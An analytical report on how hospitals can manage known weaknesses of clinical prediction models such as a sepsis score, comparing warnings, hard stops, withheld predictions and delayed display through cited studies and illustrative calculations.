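The likelihood ratio is how often the message appears with wrong predictions, divided by how often it appears with right ones. A standing disclaimer appears with every prediction, so its ratio is 1 and it doesn't change the odds that a particular prediction is wrong. It can still correct a user who thought the software never erred, but it lowers that user's trust in every prediction by the same amount.

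Suppose a case-specific warning appears with 80% of wrong predictions and 20% of right ones, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 4. If a quarter of predictions are wrong, the odds of an error are 1 to 3 before the warning and 4 to 3 after it, so the probability rises from 25% to 57%. The absence of a warning is also informative, because it lowers the probability to about 8%.

A note that appears for every patient receiving cancer treatment falls between these two. A clinician who had assumed the model's overall error rate of 10% learns from it that the rate for these patients is 25%. But the note is the same whether a particular patient's score is right or wrong. Cabrera and colleagues' descriptions of subgroups where an AI performs poorly were of this kind, and they worked best when people could combine them with something they saw in the individual item.

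Warnings may not need a second AI model to be more specific than this. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the patient's age triggered one bias. Every hospital records age, so software could have marked exactly the predictions that this bias affected. For the sepsis model, a rule might flag predictions for patients with both recent chemotherapy and a low white blood cell count, if a review of past cases showed that this combination accounted for many of the errors.

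### What a false warning costs

A warning on a correct prediction can make the clinician reject good advice or do a needless check. It also makes the next warning less credible, as other repeated false alarms do. The less often the model errs, the larger the share of warnings that are false, just as most alerts about a rare condition are false.

The table applies the detector described above to 1,000 predictions. For illustration, it assumes that warnings lead clinicians to reject an additional 40% of the marked predictions that are wrong and 20% of those that are right. It also assumes that clinicians reach the right decision when they reject a wrong prediction, but not when they reject a right one.

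| Share of predictions that are wrong | Warnings on wrong predictions | Warnings on right predictions | Share of warnings that are justified | Errors prevented | Errors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the traffic-light trial | 400 | 100 | 80% | 160 | 20 |
| 25% | 200 | 150 | 57% | 80 | 30 |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% | 32 | 36 |

The detector prevents eight errors for each one it adds under the trial's conditions, but it does slightly more harm than good when only one prediction in ten is wrong. A hospital could therefore benefit from showing the warning only for the patient group where the model is known to be weak, even if showing it for everyone would be harmful on balance.

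Errors that the detector misses can also do harm. At an error rate of 25%, 50 of the 250 wrong predictions would carry no warning. A clinician who might have looked at those predictions critically before the hospital introduced the detector could now take the absence of a warning as a sign that they are correct, especially if the display shows a green light. The table leaves this effect out, and a trial could measure it only by reporting errors without warnings separately.

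All of these figures depend on how often a warning appears with wrong and with right predictions. A hospital can estimate both rates before any clinician sees the warning by applying the rule that triggers it to past patients' records, comparing the marked scores with what later happened, and having reviewers check the uncertain cases. If the rule marked right and wrong scores about equally often, the warning would be no more informative than a disclaimer. If nearly every marked score proved wrong, the hospital would have little reason to show those scores.

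## What do technical safeguards achieve, and what new errors do they cause?

A technical safeguard works even when clinicians have never heard of the problem it addresses. But it also affects patients for whom the clinician or the model was right. A block on a dangerous drug combination can delay treatment for the few patients who need both drugs, and a filter meant to hide wrong predictions also hides some right ones. Clinicians can also draw the wrong conclusion when the software leaves something out.

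### Blocking a dangerous order

In *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (2018), Powers, Shiffman and colleagues also count an alert as a hard stop if only a third party can override it. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a slightly weaker version in a randomized trial published in 2010. The alert concerned prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in people who take warfarin. Strom told Penn Medicine that this was one of very few drug interactions shown to matter.

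If a clinician tried to order both drugs for a patient, the "nearly hard stop" blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed the combination. The control group got the hospitals' usual measure, a warning from a pharmacist. The trial included 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. Their orders set off 342 alerts in six months.

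The researchers defined the desired response as not reordering the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57.2% of alerts in the nearly-hard-stop group and 13.5% in the control group. The ethics board had at first refused to approve the study because it thought the block would so obviously work that a control group would be unethical. It later stopped the trial early because two patients in the nearly-hard-stop group had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin when they needed immediate treatment. None of the four came to harm, but the delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*.

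The main outcome could not have revealed the problem, because it counted clinicians as giving the desired response even if they gave up on an antibiotic the patient needed or ordered it again after 11 minutes. In the Seoul study of medication alerts, clinicians re-entered enough orders over 48 hours to change the results.

Clinicians in the nearly-hard-stop group received 194 alerts and dropped 111 of those orders. At the control group's rate, they would have dropped about 26. By this rough calculation, the block prevented about 85 more orders and delayed treatment for four patients, or about one delay for every 21 orders prevented. The order counts don't show how many serious bleeds the block prevented. It would be about four if the combination causes a serious bleed in one patient in 20, and about one if it does so in one in 100.

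The Philadelphia hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the prescriber when someone orders both drugs. About 300 patients a year still received the combination, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

### Hard stops compared with soft stops

Most of the 32 studies that Powers and colleagues reviewed found that hard stops improved care. Only four compared them directly with soft stops, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*. Hard stops worked better in three of these, and in the fourth the two worked about equally well as reminders to renew orders for physical restraints. No study compared the rates of adverse events, so the review can't show whether hard stops cause more harm than soft ones.

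The term "hard stop" isn't a reliable guide to what a study tested. *Three stages of laboratory stewardship in improving appropriate Clostridioides difficile testing* describes a "hard stop" that doctors could click past just by acknowledging that the patient had diarrhoea and had not taken laxatives, which makes it a soft stop in the terms used here. The hospital later had infectious disease physicians review the orders.

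Several newer studies concern the same test, which detects *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea in hospital patients. Up to 15% of healthy adults carry it without symptoms, and the most sensitive test can't distinguish carriers from people who are ill. If a doctor tests a carrier whose diarrhoea comes from a laxative, the result may lead to needless treatment.

*Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* (Shallal, Cherabuddi and colleagues, 2023) examines a hard stop on *C. difficile* testing at five Michigan hospitals. Once a patient had been in hospital for more than three days, the software blocked the test if the patient had taken a laxative or similar drug within 48 hours, was under a year old, or had been tested recently. A doctor who disagreed could ask the medical director of infection prevention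 to review the case and lift the block.

Test orders fell by 28%, and the rate of infections that began in hospital fell by 58%. The second figure is hard to interpret because US hospitals count an infection of this kind whenever a test is positive, so blocking tests lowers the count even if just as many patients are ill. The infection rate also fell by more than test orders did, so either the blocked tests would have been positive unusually often or something else changed. The study compared 2018 and 2019 with the two years from April 2020, when pandemic hygiene may have reduced infections.

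Doctors obtained 289 overrides and carried out 248 tests, of which 26 were positive. Twenty of those detected the bacterium's toxin, which is better evidence of illness than its genetic material alone. An absolute block would have delayed or prevented these diagnoses. The number of infections among patients whose doctors accepted the block is unknown because nobody tested those patients, though Shallal and colleagues found no patient readmitted because of a delayed test.

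*Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) compares the two types of stop at a single hospital in New York State. The hospital first introduced a soft stop on testing patients who were taking laxatives. For six months, a physician contacted every doctor who ignored it and asked them to cancel the test. The hospital's ratio of reported to expected infections did not change, but it fell after a hard stop replaced the soft one.

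This agrees with the three earlier comparisons, but the hospital introduced the hard stop after it had trained the departments that ordered the most tests. The infection ratio also depends on positive tests, so it has the same weakness as the Michigan figures. Both hospital systems had a financial reason to prefer a lower count, since a high rate of reported infections costs US hospitals money.

### How clinicians get around a block

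Clinicians who find a block unreasonable may work around it. In one study reviewed by Powers and colleagues, a hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could complete a note template. Doctors stopped using the template and recorded the purpose no more often than before. In another study, the researchers suspected that users entered false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. In a third, many clinicians clicked through a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even when this left contradictory information in the record.

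False entries can do more damage than an ignored alert, because an invented value stays in the patient's record, where the next clinician can read it and a predictive model may use it as an input. Hard stops were better accepted at hospitals that had involved users in the design and responded quickly to complaints. One study attributed the acceptance to the low number of hard stops.

Reducing the use of a treatment can also harm patients who benefit from it. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all the alerts improved prescribing. But surgical infections rose after the introduction of one alert, which aimed to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment around heart surgery. The review does not establish that the alert caused the rise.

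Hard stops are difficult to use for a known limitation of a sepsis model because they block specific actions, such as orders, and can't stop a clinician from being reassured by a low score. The hospital could block a related action, for instance by preventing a doctor from discharging a chemotherapy patient with a fever until someone has taken a blood culture. That would catch some dangerous decisions, but it wouldn't help a patient who stays on the ward while everyone waits for the score to rise.

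### Withholding the prediction

Selective prediction is meant to withhold misleading scores. Researchers have mostly evaluated it in simulations that combine decisions clinicians and a model made separately. These simulations assume that clinicians who learn that the model has withheld a prediction will decide exactly as they would without a model.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption in a vignette study. They recruited 259 clinicians from nine US states, nearly all in hospital medicine. Each read nine cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were each contributing, and chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three conditions, or none.

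All the clinicians did the first three cases without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all the model's predictions, and 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead. Three of the six cases contained at least one such prediction. A clinician in the second group might therefore see scores for heart failure and lung disease but none for pneumonia.

The table covers only decisions where the model was likely to mislead. Missed treatment is the share of patients who needed a treatment and didn't get it, and needless treatment is the share who got one they didn't need.

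| | Without AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needless treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| False positive diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Each row comes from a separate statistical model, so the error rates don't average exactly to the accuracy figures. The confidence intervals are also wide. For example, the interval for the 55% figure runs from 40% to 69%.

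Withholding the predictions removed the needless treatment they had caused, but clinicians missed needed treatment as often when the model deferred as when they saw its wrong predictions. Out of 100 patients who needed a particular treatment, 42 would go without it when the model deferred, compared with 31 if their clinicians had no AI. Jabbour and colleagues consider missed treatment the more dangerous error in respiratory failure, where a delayed antibiotic may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

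The results for diagnosis were more favourable. Withholding restored almost all the accuracy lost to wrong predictions on diagnosis, the preregistered main outcome. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but the increase was not significant. The researchers reasonably put treatment first in the paper because treatment is what affects patients, but the significant rise in missed care comes from a secondary outcome.

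The comparison with unaided work also has a weakness, because the cases without AI always came first and clinicians may have become less inclined to treat as the survey went on. That would raise missed treatment in both groups, where it did rise by almost the same amount. But wrong predictions are enough to explain the rise in the group that saw them, so the similarity doesn't show that clinicians' inclination to treat changed over time. A third group that did all nine cases without AI would have settled the question. The researchers also compared each group only with the unaided cases, so the paper contains no test of the difference between 50% and 55%.

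### Why a missing prediction isn't neutral

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed treatment, neither of which they measured. Clinicians may have taken the lack of a score as a sign that the disease was absent. They may also have paid more attention to the conditions for which they saw a score, because those came to mind more easily.

The diagnostic results fit the first explanation. When the model deferred, false positive diagnoses were seven percentage points lower than without AI and missed diagnoses were seven points higher, as if clinicians had leaned toward "no disease" in every patient. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence.

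If clinicians misunderstood the deferral message, they did so despite a direct attempt to prevent it. Before seeing any deferrals, they had to answer a question about what the message meant, and they could continue only after choosing the answer that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. They answered this question minutes before they had to apply the answer, whereas hospital staff might have answered it a year earlier or never.

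Experience with decision support might help. Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who said they had never used such a tool in practice and by two points among the 78 who had. But the experienced clinicians were older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference for significance. The question about experience was also ambiguous, and many clinicians probably thought it was about AI, because about 70% of them said they had never interacted with a decision support tool even though they worked in hospitals, where drug alerts are common in ordering systems.

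Withholding a sepsis score might cause fewer problems than withholding part of the three-part display in this study. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a wildlife conservation task, in which the software showed either its whole output or nothing, and withholding the output reduced the harm from wrong predictions. A sepsis model produces only one score, so there would be no other scores to distract clinicians when it is withheld. They could still mistake the blank for a low score, especially on a patient list where most other patients' scores are low.

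### What a real detector would do

The researchers in this study already had the right answers, because at least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record. They used the physicians' diagnoses to choose 28 of the model's 135 predictions for the software to withhold. About one in ten of those 28 was correct, and the researchers included these on purpose to imitate an imperfect detector.

A hospital has no such answers when the patient arrives. Its detector has to rely on signs such as an unusual blood count, and will withhold more predictions that would have helped. The study gives a rough estimate of the benefit lost when those predictions are withheld. For the predictions that were mostly right, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% with all predictions shown, and diagnostic accuracy rose from 80% to 86%.

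These figures allow a rough estimate of when withholding predictions improves accuracy. Withholding a wrong prediction raised treatment accuracy by five points and diagnostic accuracy by nine. Withholding a correct one would lower treatment accuracy by five points and diagnostic accuracy by six, if clinicians then did as well as they do without AI. The second and third rows use the detector from the discussion of warnings, which flags 80% of wrong predictions and 20% of correct ones.

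| Detector | Share of withheld predictions that are wrong | Change in treatment accuracy | Change in diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the study | 90% | +4.0 points | +7.5 points |
| Realistic, model wrong in 25% of cases | 57% | +0.7 points | +2.6 points |
| Realistic, model wrong in 10% of cases | 31% | −1.9 points | −1.4 points |

The changes apply only to the withheld predictions. With the realistic detector, withholding loses most of its benefit even in a group where the model is wrong a quarter of the time, and it does more harm than good in a population where the model errs less often. The last two rows are probably too favourable, because they rest on the assumption that clinicians ignore the deferral when the hidden prediction was right. If deferral also makes clinicians less likely to treat in those cases, the losses would be larger.

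Hiding every sepsis score for patients receiving cancer treatment is an even blunter way to select which scores to show. If the model is right about three in four of these patients, only 25% of the hidden scores are wrong. By the same arithmetic, treatment accuracy in the group would fall by 2.5 points and diagnostic accuracy by about two. Respiratory failure and sepsis differ too much for a hospital to rely on these numbers, but they suggest that clinicians aren't necessarily better off without a model in a group where it performs worse.

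### Asking for the clinician's judgement first

A third safeguard shows the clinician every model prediction, but only after they have recorded their own judgement. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) calls this "delayed prediction" and recommends it to keep clinicians from looking mainly for evidence that supports the AI.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos first tested the idea on lay people in 2021, when they asked 199 people recruited online to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or request it. These designs, called cognitive forcing functions, reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with immediately showing the suggestion and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a hospital that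 chose displays by user preference might reject the safest one.

The experiment on skin conditions by Xu and colleagues showed that doctors, too, are influenced by whether they see a language model's explanation before or after making their own assessment. Columbia University reports that the effect was particularly strong in physicians when the explanation came first, but its summary does not give the size of the effect.

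Greater deference to the AI is harmful only when its advice is wrong. A design that makes clinicians stick to their first opinion will also make them stick to their mistakes. The participants in Cabitza and colleagues' simulations and the Dutch radiologists who assessed lung scans all gave their own opinion before seeing the AI's, which may be why they so seldom changed it. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's opinion first, so it is unclear how much of this reluctance came from the order and how much from the specialists' confidence in their own field. To choose between the two orders, a hospital would need a trial that randomized clinicians to one or the other and reported results separately for right and wrong advice.

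Hiding a prediction until the clinician has recorded an opinion can also delay urgent warnings. Three of the people interviewed for *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* objected that clinicians should see a high-risk prediction of sepsis immediately. Showing only the high scores at once would avoid that delay, but staff would soon work out that a hidden score is a low one. They would then be reassured before recording an opinion, and low scores are the ones that lead to missed sepsis in patients receiving chemotherapy.

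The sepsis score also changes every 15 minutes, whereas a radiologist reads a scan once, so clinicians could hardly enter a fresh judgement for every update. If they had to enter one per patient per shift, a nurse with six patients would have six extra entries, and a doctor covering 40 patients would have 40. Some would enter whatever revealed the score fastest, like the clinicians who clicked through the compulsory pain assessment. An opinion entered that way offers no protection, although the software would record it as the clinician's judgement.

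With chatbots, the clinician's opinion can also influence the AI. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) includes instructions for a diagnostic chatbot that, before analysing the case, asks whether the clinician wants to share an assessment. If the clinician does, the chatbot's answer is no longer an independent second opinion, and agreement between the two is weaker evidence that both are right. The software can avoid this by recording the clinician's view without passing it to the model.

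### Making the prediction easier to check

Another design tries to make clinicians check the AI's answer rather than wait for it. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) showed physicians a chest X-ray, the AI's diagnosis, and four other X-rays confirmed by physicians to show the same diagnosis. A physician who sees that the patient's X-ray looks nothing like the examples has a reason to reject the AI's diagnosis.

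The 69 participants, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 X-rays. They read three with the example images, three with a highlighted image, three with only the AI's diagnosis and three without AI. The AI was right about two-thirds of the X-rays.

| Display | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis and highlighted image | 65% | 25% |
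| AI diagnosis and example images | 69% | 27% |

The example images did not help physicians catch wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, physicians were right 27% of the time, both with the examples and with the AI's diagnosis alone. When the advice was right, they did slightly better with the examples, but the difference was well within the margin of error, which is about 12 points either way for each display.

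The experiment was a weak test of verification, because physicians who had no AI were right about only 24% of the X-rays that the AI got wrong. That left little room for the display to improve or worsen their diagnoses. The low accuracy also shows a limit of the display's design, since a physician who can't diagnose an X-ray unaided may not be able to judge whether it resembles four others.

A sepsis score is even harder to verify this way. The software could show past patients with similar scores and blood counts, but those patients would share the features that caused the model's error. If few of them were on chemotherapy, the comparison could make a misleading score look well supported.

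### Restricting or switching off the model

A hospital can also stop using a model for some patients, change the score at which it raises an alert, or switch it off. Restrictions on test orders show that such measures can directly change behaviour. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* describes three studies in which hospitals removed a particular test from the ordering screen or from clinicians' lists. The number of tests and the spending on them fell in all three. These results do not show whether any patient went without a test they needed.

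When a safeguard removes a score, clinicians lose information but can still take the same actions, so the effect depends on what they do without the score. In the earlier example, a hospital treats 500 patients with chemotherapy a year, and 20 of them develop sepsis. The model flags 12 of the 20 and gives the other eight a reassuringly low score.

If the hospital excluded these patients from the model, it would lose 12 correct alerts. If staff had already recognized half of those cases, six patients would lose a useful alert. The other eight patients would no longer have a misleading score. Suppose low scores increase the share of sepsis cases that clinicians overlook by about 32 percentage points, as missing AI prompts did for cancers among the British breast-screening readers. Without the scores, clinicians would then recognize two or three more of the eight cases but overlook the six that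 lost a useful alert, so the hospital would overlook three or four more cases of sepsis overall.

The result depends on how many cases staff find without the model. If they had already recognized ten of the 12 flagged patients, exclusion would remove useful alerts for the other two and save two or three patients, so the gains and losses would be about equal. Exclusion would also eliminate the false alerts, which would number 48 a year at a specificity of 90%. This comparison assumes that clinicians treat the absence of a score as neutral, which the deferral experiment gives reason to doubt.

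Lowering the alert threshold only for patients on chemotherapy keeps the model in use and catches more of their infections. Suppose the change raises the number of correct alerts from 12 to 16 and the number of false ones from 48 to 120. Staff would have to check 76 more alerts to find four more infected patients, or 19 for each. The positive predictive value in this group would fall from 20% to 12%, and clinicians on a cancer ward would receive most of the additional alerts. The model would still miss four infected patients, because lowering the threshold would not raise their low scores.

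An exclusion can also stay in place after it is no longer needed. A hospital that stopped using the first Epic model for a group of patients would have to test the second version on the same group to learn whether the exclusion still protected anyone. If the software simply shows no score, ward staff have no reason to ask whether the exclusion is still needed.

Switching the model off ends its benefits as well as its errors, so a hospital needs to know whether clinicians made better decisions with it. Comparing patients before and after the switch-off may not show this. The University of Michigan, for example, paused its sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic, so any change in outcomes would have been hard to interpret.

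A hospital could test the effect of its alerts by switching them off one ward at a time, in random order, while the model kept calculating scores that nobody saw. Researchers could then take the patients whose scores crossed the threshold and compare how long they waited for antibiotics, and how many died, on wards with and without alerts. They would also have to look at patients whose scores stayed low, because a misleadingly low score could harm them.

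## How do warnings and technical safeguards compare for the same known risk?

Safety engineers remove a hazard if they can, guard against it if they can't, and warn people about any danger that remains. Under this standard order, a hospital whose sepsis model performs poorly for patients receiving cancer treatment should withhold their scores rather than show them with a warning. The order is a sensible default for machinery, where a guard over a blade rarely has serious drawbacks. Withholding a score has a bigger drawback, because clinicians lose the correct predictions along with the wrong ones.

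### Remove, guard, warn

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) publishes the best-known version of the ranking. Its five levels, from strongest to weakest, are eliminating the hazard, substituting something safer, engineering controls such as machine guards, administrative controls such as training and procedures, and protective equipment. The systematic review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* explains that engineering controls rank above training because they can protect workers without changing their behavior.

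Makers of medical devices use three levels of risk control from ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. The examples in the middle column are from *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, an explanation by BSI, the British standards body. The last column applies the levels to the sepsis model.

| Level | Examples for medical devices | Equivalent for the sepsis model |
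|---|---|---|
| Safe design | Surfaces without sharp edges | Retrain the model on enough patients receiving chemotherapy |
| Protective measures | Covers against electric shock, alarms | Withhold the scores of these patients |
| Information for safety | Warnings, instructions, training | A label, an email or a note beside the score |

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), makes the order binding on manufacturers. Annex I requires them to reduce risks through safe design, then take protective measures against risks they can't eliminate, and then provide warnings and, where appropriate, training. Even with safeguards in place, they must inform users of any remaining risk.

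The regulation also requires manufacturers to reduce risks only as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio", so a manufacturer could argue against withholding every score in a group where the model is usually right. ISO 14971 similarly requires manufacturers to check that a new control doesn't introduce new risks. BSI notes that if the remaining risk still outweighs the benefit, manufacturers can restrict the device's intended use, for example to exclude vulnerable patients. A restriction that appears only in the instructions is just information, but it becomes a technical safeguard when the software enforces it.

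In June, ISO (2026) published guidance on applying the standard to devices that use machine learning, but not to those that use large language models. In the final draft, ISO says the guidance adds no new requirements. The order of controls is therefore the same for an infusion pump and a sepsis model that counts as a medical device.

ISO 14971 does not apply to clinical decisions or define acceptable risk, according to *Embedded Sensor Systems in Medical Devices*. A hospital that finds a weakness in a model it has bought is more likely to use a ranking written for hospitals. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) created one in 2001, based on the NIOSH version. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015) recommends the VA ranking to hospitals deciding what to change after a patient is harmed. The Institute for Safe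 Medication Practices (ISMP) has its own ranking, restated in 2026 in ECRI's *Implement High-Leverage and Layered Risk-Reduction Strategies Using ISMP’s Hierarchy of Effectiveness*. In England, 483 patient safety specialists have completed a national course that encouraged them to use the NIOSH levels, according to *Fall prevention through a systems approach*.

The VA and ISMP rankings both put hard stops at the top and ordinary training at the bottom, but they differ on warnings. The VA puts audible alarms and caution labels in its weakest group, but puts a computer alert about a drug interaction in the middle group, as a software enhancement. ISMP puts all warnings and alerts in the middle. Under the device rules, alarms are protective measures, but *Risk minimization*, a page by the consultancy Johner Institute, classes a pop-up about interacting drugs as information, the lowest level.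 A note beside a sepsis score could rank in the middle or at the bottom, depending on which list the hospital uses.

The classification matters in practice because the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, advises them to find at least one stronger or intermediate action for each root cause of an incident (*Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions*). Suppose a patient on chemotherapy dies of sepsis after a reassuringly low score. An email to staff would not meet that advice, but another pop-up would if the hospital classed it as a software enhancement, even if clinicians already dismiss most pop-ups on that screen.

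### The argument from memory and attention

Warnings rank low because they work only if people notice and remember them. In a one-page version of its ranking, the VA's National Center for Patient Safety says the weaker actions, including "warnings and labels", rely on memory and vigilance (NCPS). ISMP similarly argues in its article that training does not guarantee that staff have learned something or will apply it in the right circumstances, and that they can forget it if their routine work doesn't reinforce it. A doctor who rarely treats cancer patients, for example, will get little practice at doubting the sepsis score.

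The National Patient Safety Foundation adds that retraining a clinician who made an error doesn't prevent colleagues from making the same one. Training everybody helps only for a while, because staff leave and people forget even notorious incidents.

Hard stops changed clinicians' behaviour more than soft stops did in three of four direct comparisons, and a video about AI's pitfalls made no detectable difference to radiologists' errors. But the hard-stop studies mostly counted orders, so they are stronger evidence that hard stops change what clinicians do than that they make patients safer.

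### The critics' case

In *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017) question whether hospitals should use the ranking at all. They classified 42 controls that teams at four NHS hospitals had planned after looking for hazards in their own work. Thirty-five were administrative controls and therefore "weak", six were engineering controls, and one was a substitution, which replaced several types of pump with a standard model. An earlier review they cite found a similar pattern after incident investigations: 78% of controls were administrative and only 3.3% eliminated a hazard.

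These counts could mean that hospitals design controls badly, or that the ranking suits hospitals poorly. Liberati and colleagues favour the second explanation, but they did not measure whether any of the 42 controls worked, so their data illustrate their case against the ranking but can't prove it.

They object that the categories are too crude. "Training" covers both a lecture and a team rehearsing an emergency in a simulator, and the two are unlikely to have the same effect. The VA ranking partly reflects this difference by placing simulation-based training, with refresher sessions, in its middle group. The two researchers who classified the 42 controls also disagreed at first about six of them. They classed a trolley that kept sepsis equipment within reach as administrative, although it saves time whether or not staff remember where the hospital used to keep the equipment. In the ranking,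 that kind of advantage usually belongs to engineering controls.

A control also has to fit its hazard. When staff don't know how to perform a procedure, for example, training may do more good than new equipment, according to Fred Manuele, a safety specialist cited by Liberati and colleagues. The ranking also leaves out whether managers support a control and whether influential clinicians accept it. The doctors who abandoned a note template to escape a compulsory field showed that acceptance matters for technical safeguards too.

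The evidence behind the hospital rankings is thin. The National Academies' *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) reviewed the error-reduction strategies of ten organizations and found that most of the proposed interventions rested on expert opinion. ISMP attributes its ranking to the science of human factors engineering, but the only reference its article lists is a 1999 report on deaths from medical errors. Some newer research can't supply the missing evidence because it assumes the ranking is correct. For example, *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, a 2026 study of incident reports in mental health care, grades recommendations by their level in the ranking. This method can show how many recommendations are "weak" but not whether they fail.

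Strong controls can also create new hazards. A nearly hard stop on one drug combination delayed urgent treatment for four patients, and clinicians who saw a deferral message in place of a prediction missed needed treatment more often than they did without AI. ISMP puts automation and computerization in its top group of controls, but a sepsis model is itself automation, and the hazard here is that clinicians over-rely on it. *Risk Management Tools & Resources*, from the insurer MedPro, warns that computerized order entry can flood clinicians with alerts and lead them to rely on the system too much.

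The ranking is a reasonable guide to how reliably a control will change what clinicians do. Whether the change will help also depends on what the control takes away, so the ranking predicts that poorly.

### The net value of a control

The earlier condition for a useful warning counted all errors equally. A fuller formula, which works for any control, gives each kind of error its own weight:

net value = (*W* × *H*) − (*R* × *B*).

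*W* is the number of wrong predictions that clinicians no longer follow because of the control, and *H* is the average harm avoided by not following one. *R* is the number of right predictions they no longer follow because of the control, and *B* is the average benefit lost by not following one.

Both averages are measured against what the clinician would have done without a score, so they are smaller than the full harm of a missed case.

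Some hard stops block almost nothing useful. ISMP's example is vincristine, a chemotherapy drug that is given into a vein and is usually fatal if injected into the spinal fluid. Software can prevent anyone from changing the route on the order. No patient needs the blocked action, so *R* is close to zero and the best control is the one that stops the most errors. The ranking is most reliable in cases like this. It is less reliable for a sepsis model that is right about most of the affected patients, because *R* can be larger than *W*.

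The formula leaves out money and staff time, which a hospital could subtract from the net value if it expressed them in the same units. *How can health care organisations make and justify decisions about risk reduction*, based on interviews with 21 people from five industries, argues that health care needs an agreed way to weigh risk reduction against cost.

### An email, a warning and a withheld score

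The numbers in this example are invented. The sepsis model makes 1,000 predictions a year for patients receiving cancer treatment, and 300 of them are wrong. Without any control, clinicians follow all 1,000. Losing a right prediction does one point of harm on average, and following a wrong one does four. Following a wrong prediction is worse because many of the wrong ones miss an infection, while most right ones are low scores for patients without sepsis, where ignoring the score usually leads to nothing worse than an extra check.

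An email can fail at any of the steps described earlier, and Baseman, Revere and colleagues (2013), in *Public health communications and alert fatigue*, describe a similar chain for public health messages. Suppose half the clinicians read the hospital's email, 40% of those recall it when they see an affected score, and half of those act on it by examining the patient again. The chance that the email leads to a second look is then

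0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 10%.

Clinicians don't have to remember a warning that appears beside each score. Suppose they notice it and take a second look 40% of the time, and that any second look leads them to drop 70% of the wrong predictions and 20% of the right ones. The email then stops clinicians from following 300 × 10% × 70% = 21 wrong predictions and 700 × 10% × 20% = 14 right ones. Withholding the predictions removes all 1,000, of which 300 are wrong and 700 are right.

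| Control | Wrong predictions no longer followed | Right predictions no longer followed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 21 | 14 | +70 points |
| Warning on each affected prediction | 84 | 56 | +280 points |
| Withholding all 1,000 | 300 | 700 | +500 points |

On these assumptions, the order matches the engineers' ranking. It would stay the same even if every clinician read the email, because a second look would still follow only 20% of the time and the email's net value would rise to 140 points. To match withholding, the warning would have to prompt a second look at about 71% of the affected predictions. If clinicians tired of the warning and took a second look only 10% of the time, it would be worth no more than the email.

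Withholding wins here even though clinicians lose more than twice as many right predictions as wrong ones. That depends on the error rate. If *e* is the share of affected predictions that are wrong, the same assumptions give these net values:

- withholding: 5,000*e* − 1,000
- warning: 1,200*e* − 80
- email: 300*e* − 20

| Share of predictions that are wrong | Email | Warning | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
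| 40% | +100 | +400 | +1,000 |
| 30% | +70 | +280 | +500 |
| 25% | +55 | +220 | +250 |
| 20% | +40 | +160 | 0 |
| 10% | +10 | +40 | −500 |
| 5% | −5 | −20 | −750 |

Withholding is the best choice only when the error rate is above about 24%, and below 20% it is worse than doing nothing. The emailed warning remains worthwhile down to about 7%. Below that, it does slight harm, because the few errors it prevents don't make up for the many correct predictions it makes clinicians drop.

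### What could reverse the result

At the original error rate of 30%, withholding is better than the warning only if following a wrong prediction does at least three times as much harm as losing a right one. If it did only twice as much harm, withholding would have a net value of −100 points and the warning +112. The hospital's clinicians would have to agree on this ratio before they saw the results. Otherwise, they could pick the value that justified the control they already preferred.

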